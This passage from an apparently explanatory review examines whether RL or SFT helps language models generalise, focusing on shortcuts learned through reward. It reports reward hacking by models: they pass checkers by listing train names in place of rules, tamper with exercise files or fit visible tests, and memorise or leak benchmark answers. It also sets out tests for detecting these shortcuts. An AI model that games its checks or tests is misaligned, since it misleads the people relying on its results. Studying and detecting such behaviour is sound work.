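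The gradient and data-selection explanations come closer to explaining out-of-domain generalisation, because they concern what a model learns as well as what it keeps. DFT produced large gains on mathematics benchmarks, but Wu and colleagues trained and tested mostly within the same subject. In Lu and colleagues' study, SFT on filtered images did only slightly better on new datasets than the starting model. Neither study changed a stated rule. Removing hard hands from the card-game data, or giving less weight to surprising tokens, would still leave the jack counting as 10 in every prompt.

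A matched comparison of SFT and RL could separate learning a transferable rule from preserving an old skill if the base model couldn't yet follow the rule, because it would then have no old skill to preserve. Each method would need one run with a fixed rule and one with a rule that varies. If RL did better than SFT with the fixed rule, it would have learned something that the training data didn't require. If both methods succeeded only with varied rules, the data would more likely explain why models learn transferable rules, even if RL were still better at preserving old skills.

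## Shortcuts learned through reward

RL has no built-in protection against shortcuts. An outcome reward depends only on whether a program accepts the final answer, so training reinforces any way of getting an answer accepted. This could be using the intended method, guessing, recalling a memorised answer, exploiting a flaw in the checking program, or following a habit that happens to work in all the training environments. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward by exploiting the checker instead of doing the task.

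### A checker that accepts the wrong method

Suppose a text-to-SQL model has to answer questions such as "How many customers bought a book?" The right query counts each customer once. A simpler query counts sales, which gives the same number unless somebody bought more than one book. A checker runs the model's query and compares the result with the correct number. In 90% of the training databases, nobody bought more than one book, so the checker accepts the simpler query. It accepts that query in only 10% of the test databases.

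Before RL, the model writes the simple query in 2 of 8 rollouts and attempts the right one in the other 6, succeeding in 4. GRPO then gives these average advantages:

| Training questions | Simple query | Attempts at the right query |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% where the simple query passes | +0.58 | −0.19 |
| The 10% where it fails | −1.00 | +0.33 |
| All | +0.42 | −0.14 |

Training therefore favours the simple query. If the model comes to always use it, its success rate rises from 72.5% to 90% on the training databases and falls from 52.5% to 10% on the test databases. SFT on the right queries would not create this problem, because every reference answer counts each customer once. RL rewards any accepted answer, which helps when a question has several good solutions, but here it also rewards the shortcut.

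The result depends on how well the model can already do the task. If its attempts at the right query succeeded 95% of the time, they would earn more reward than the simple query, and RL would favour them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a milder effect: RL removes rejected answers but keeps the accepted ones in their old proportions. On a question where the simple query passes, this would leave 2 simple queries for every 4 right ones, so the simple query's share would rise only from 25% to 33%. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns on one can change its answers to others.

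Random errors in the checker do less harm than systematic ones. If a checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a method with success rate r earns an average reward of 0.2 + 0.6r, so the better method still earns more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, also concludes that their structure matters. It adds that a model can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces answers that trigger it.

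### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration of a shortcut learned through reward uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO, the algorithm that Chu and colleagues later used for the card game. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

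When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still got past the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but had learned to move right instead of finding the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation. Lin and colleagues' fake environment also distinguishes this failure from a loss of skill, since it shows whether a model can still play but follows the old rule.

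An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accident rate by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

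The follow-up's agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but none varied the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, their agents became much better at finding it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The amount of variation needed evidently depends on the task. In a maze game, agents that had learned to go to the top right corner for cheese kept doing so until the cheese's training positions covered quite a large area.

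These experiments had no supervised comparison. A network trained to copy an expert's moves in the original levels would face the same ambiguity, because the expert would also always finish at the right-hand end.

### Learning from eight problems

With very few training problems, a language model can earn reward by memorising the answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on as few as eight problems, which they repeated to fill each batch. The table shows how many points each model trained on eight mathematics problems had gained when the training reward first came within 1% of its maximum.

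| Model | Step at which reward levelled off | MATH-500 | SCP-Hard (difficult science problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +3.9 |

Llama mastered the eight problems first but learned least from them. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. They had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each correct response supported its final answer. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning did so far less often than Qwen's.

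Llama also learned wrong answers easily. The researchers replaced some of the reference answers to 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of how many references were wrong, but its test scores suffered once half were wrong. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of the references wrong.

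Memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Llama was already instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models came straight from pretraining and had more to gain from learning to finish and format their answers. Llama's 10.8-point improvement on MATH-500 also shows that it learned something that worked on new problems.

In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, SFT was part of the remedy because it prepared the model to generalise from RL. They started with the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-3B, ran SFT on 43,500 mathematics problems with either full reasoning or only the final solutions, and then ran RL on eight problems. RL brought substantial gains only after SFT on full reasoning. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics increased those gains but couldn't replace the reasoning data.

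### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that RL with random rewards, which do not favour correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answer. The open model families Llama 3 and OLMo 2 often gained nothing from such spurious rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which on balance makes likely tokens even more likely. Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel out. Once a probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, clipping ignores further pushes in the same direction but keeps those in the opposite direction. If a token starts at 0.5, clipping ignores upward pushes above 0.6 and downward pushes below 0.4. For a token that starts at 0.85, it ignores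 downward pushes below 0.68 but never ignores upward ones, because the upper limit would be 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

Random rewards could strengthen a habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python-style code without running it, and its answers tend to be better when it reasons this way. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

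RL on an unrelated task can have an effect of similar size. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.0 points. The model can hardly have learned that much mathematics from eight graph puzzles, so most of the gain probably came from skills or habits it already had.

### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often a model completed the rest word for word:

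| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each problem's text. This is strong evidence of leakage, but it doesn't prove that leakage caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each length.

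With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 answers from the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded as the expressions got longer. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones caused performance to collapse.

Even the "correct" reward in this experiment could encourage a shortcut, because it gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. One printed problem is 45² plus 81² minus a complicated fraction, with the answer 8586.000365. A model that ignored the fraction and answered 8586 would earn 0.9998 out of 1. If many problems were like this, some of the improvement could come from learning which terms to skip.

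Wu and colleagues say their results rule out the alternative explanation that Qwen benefits from random rewards because it is good at mathematics. That seems too strong, because the new test changed the type of problem as well as removing the leakage. There are few ways to evaluate a long arithmetic expression, so making Qwen's most frequent method even more common might not help. New competition problems would match MATH-500 more closely. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which fits the leakage explanation, although AIME problems are also harder.

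Part of the gain may come from a baseline that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that developers put around each question, greatly reduced the Qwen model's accuracy before RL. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and also argue that the reported baselines were too low.

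*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes a memorisation explanation, in which uninformative rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. But leakage can't easily explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo 2 checkpoint was trained with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Random tokens contain no mathematics to learn, so training must have brought out abilities the models already had, perhaps including the ability to state a final answer in the required form.

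*Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could make a likely response more common, whether that response is a memorised solution, a useful method or a readable format.

### Lists instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of language models exploiting a checker. Each of its 1,000 tasks describes some trains, gives each one's direction, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker tests the model's rule on the same trains, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

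To detect such answers, the researchers checked every answer again after renaming all the trains and cars. Renaming breaks an answer that lists the old names, but a rule about red cars still works. The table shows how many answers passed only the first check, then compares the two checks on the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks, ordinary checker | Hardest tasks, after renaming |
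|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 77% | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 5% | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano found a valid rule in only 3% of the hardest tasks, yet the ordinary check would make it look much better than GPT-5 on them. It used no shortcuts on the easiest tasks, where it almost always found the rule. This fits the text-to-SQL example, in which RL favoured the wrong query because attempts at the right one often failed.

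Helff and colleagues say that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with RL on automatically checked answers. None of the models without this training used them, but neither did two models that had it, OLMo-3 and GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model with RL, using the ordinary checker for one and the renaming checker for the other. In the first copy, rewards under the two checkers began to diverge around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second, the gap stayed near zero, so changing the checker was enough to prevent the shortcut.

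### When the habit carries over

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns to exploit one checker also does so elsewhere. They turned the arithmetic game Countdown into a programming exercise that a model could pass either by solving the problem or by tampering with the exercise's files. Of eight models trained directly with RL, two learned to cheat.

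The researchers then added an SFT stage with about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the tests, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. After this SFT stage, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate to over 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before SFT, Qwen's rate stayed near zero throughout RL.

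The habit spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks, where the models could see a few of the tests for each task. Another language model judged which of the solutions that passed these visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to be cheats rose from 4% before training to 41% after SFT and RL, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after SFT but reached 17% after RL. Rates were lower on a second, harder set of programming tasks.

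The method of cheating had also changed, from tampering with files to writing code that fitted only the visible tests, so what transferred was broader than a single trick. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones. But penalising cheating during RL cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which suggests the training reward was a major cause.

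A shortcut can also fail on new tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes RL on agents that use a computer's command line. When the agents could exploit the checker that graded their work, scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on others, mainly because the agents learned to stop early. Starting RL from a model trained with SFT on more varied data reduced the problem. The paper suggests that a model with the skills to solve its training tasks is less likely to exploit shortcuts.

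### Telling a shortcut from transfer

Each route to reward calls for a different change to the test:

| Suspected route | Change | Sign of a shortcut | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the checker | Score the same answers with a stricter checker | Many answers no longer pass | Flaws that both checkers share |
| Memorised problems | Use problems written after the model's training | The gain disappears | Gains from better formatting |
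| A regularity of the environments | Vary one feature at a time | Success falls to the level of an agent that can't see the goal | Features that never vary |

Renaming the trains, for example, exposes rules that only list train names, but not every wrong rule. If only red cars matter, but every eastbound train in the task also happens to have a short car, the rule "a train goes east if it has a short car" may pass the check with both the original and the new names. New trains that follow the true rule would expose the wrong one. The perturbation tests used to find shortcuts in other trained models also apply here.

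The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding a run with uninformative rewards as a control. In the original experiment, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points and random rewards a gain of 21.4, so only 7.7 points seem to have depended on the rewards being correct.

Sampling many answers to each problem can help distinguish a new skill from an old one that the model now uses more often. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics often raised a model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that Qwen3-14B-Base rarely solved, the single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. These gains don't prove that the model learned a new skill, because a guess with a 0.3% chance of being right has about a 95%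 chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### Implications for "RL generalizes"

These experiments show that models trained with RL can memorise answers, learn the wrong goal and carry a bad habit over to new tasks. Most had no matching SFT run, so they don't show that SFT would have transferred better. Whether RL generalises therefore depends on what the checker accepts, how much the environments vary and what the model can already do before RL. More RL does not reliably fix these problems. OLMo-3.1, which used shortcuts in 13 tasks, was trained in the same way as OLMo-3 except for a longer RL stage, and RL also failed to fix Chu and colleagues' over-trained navigation model.

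These objections apply more to some of the earlier evidence for the slogan than to the rest. Chu and colleagues used a Llama model and changed the rule of the game, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for their results. Gains by Qwen models on public mathematics benchmarks, such as those in Tan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5, are more doubtful. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of leakage in Qwen3, and both Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained models from that family.

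Leakage may also favour RL over SFT. RL reinforces the model's own answers, which may include memorised solutions, while SFT on another model's solutions may replace the memorised ones. Testing both methods on newly written problems, alongside an RL run with random rewards, would show how much of RL's lead in mathematics comes from learning to solve problems.
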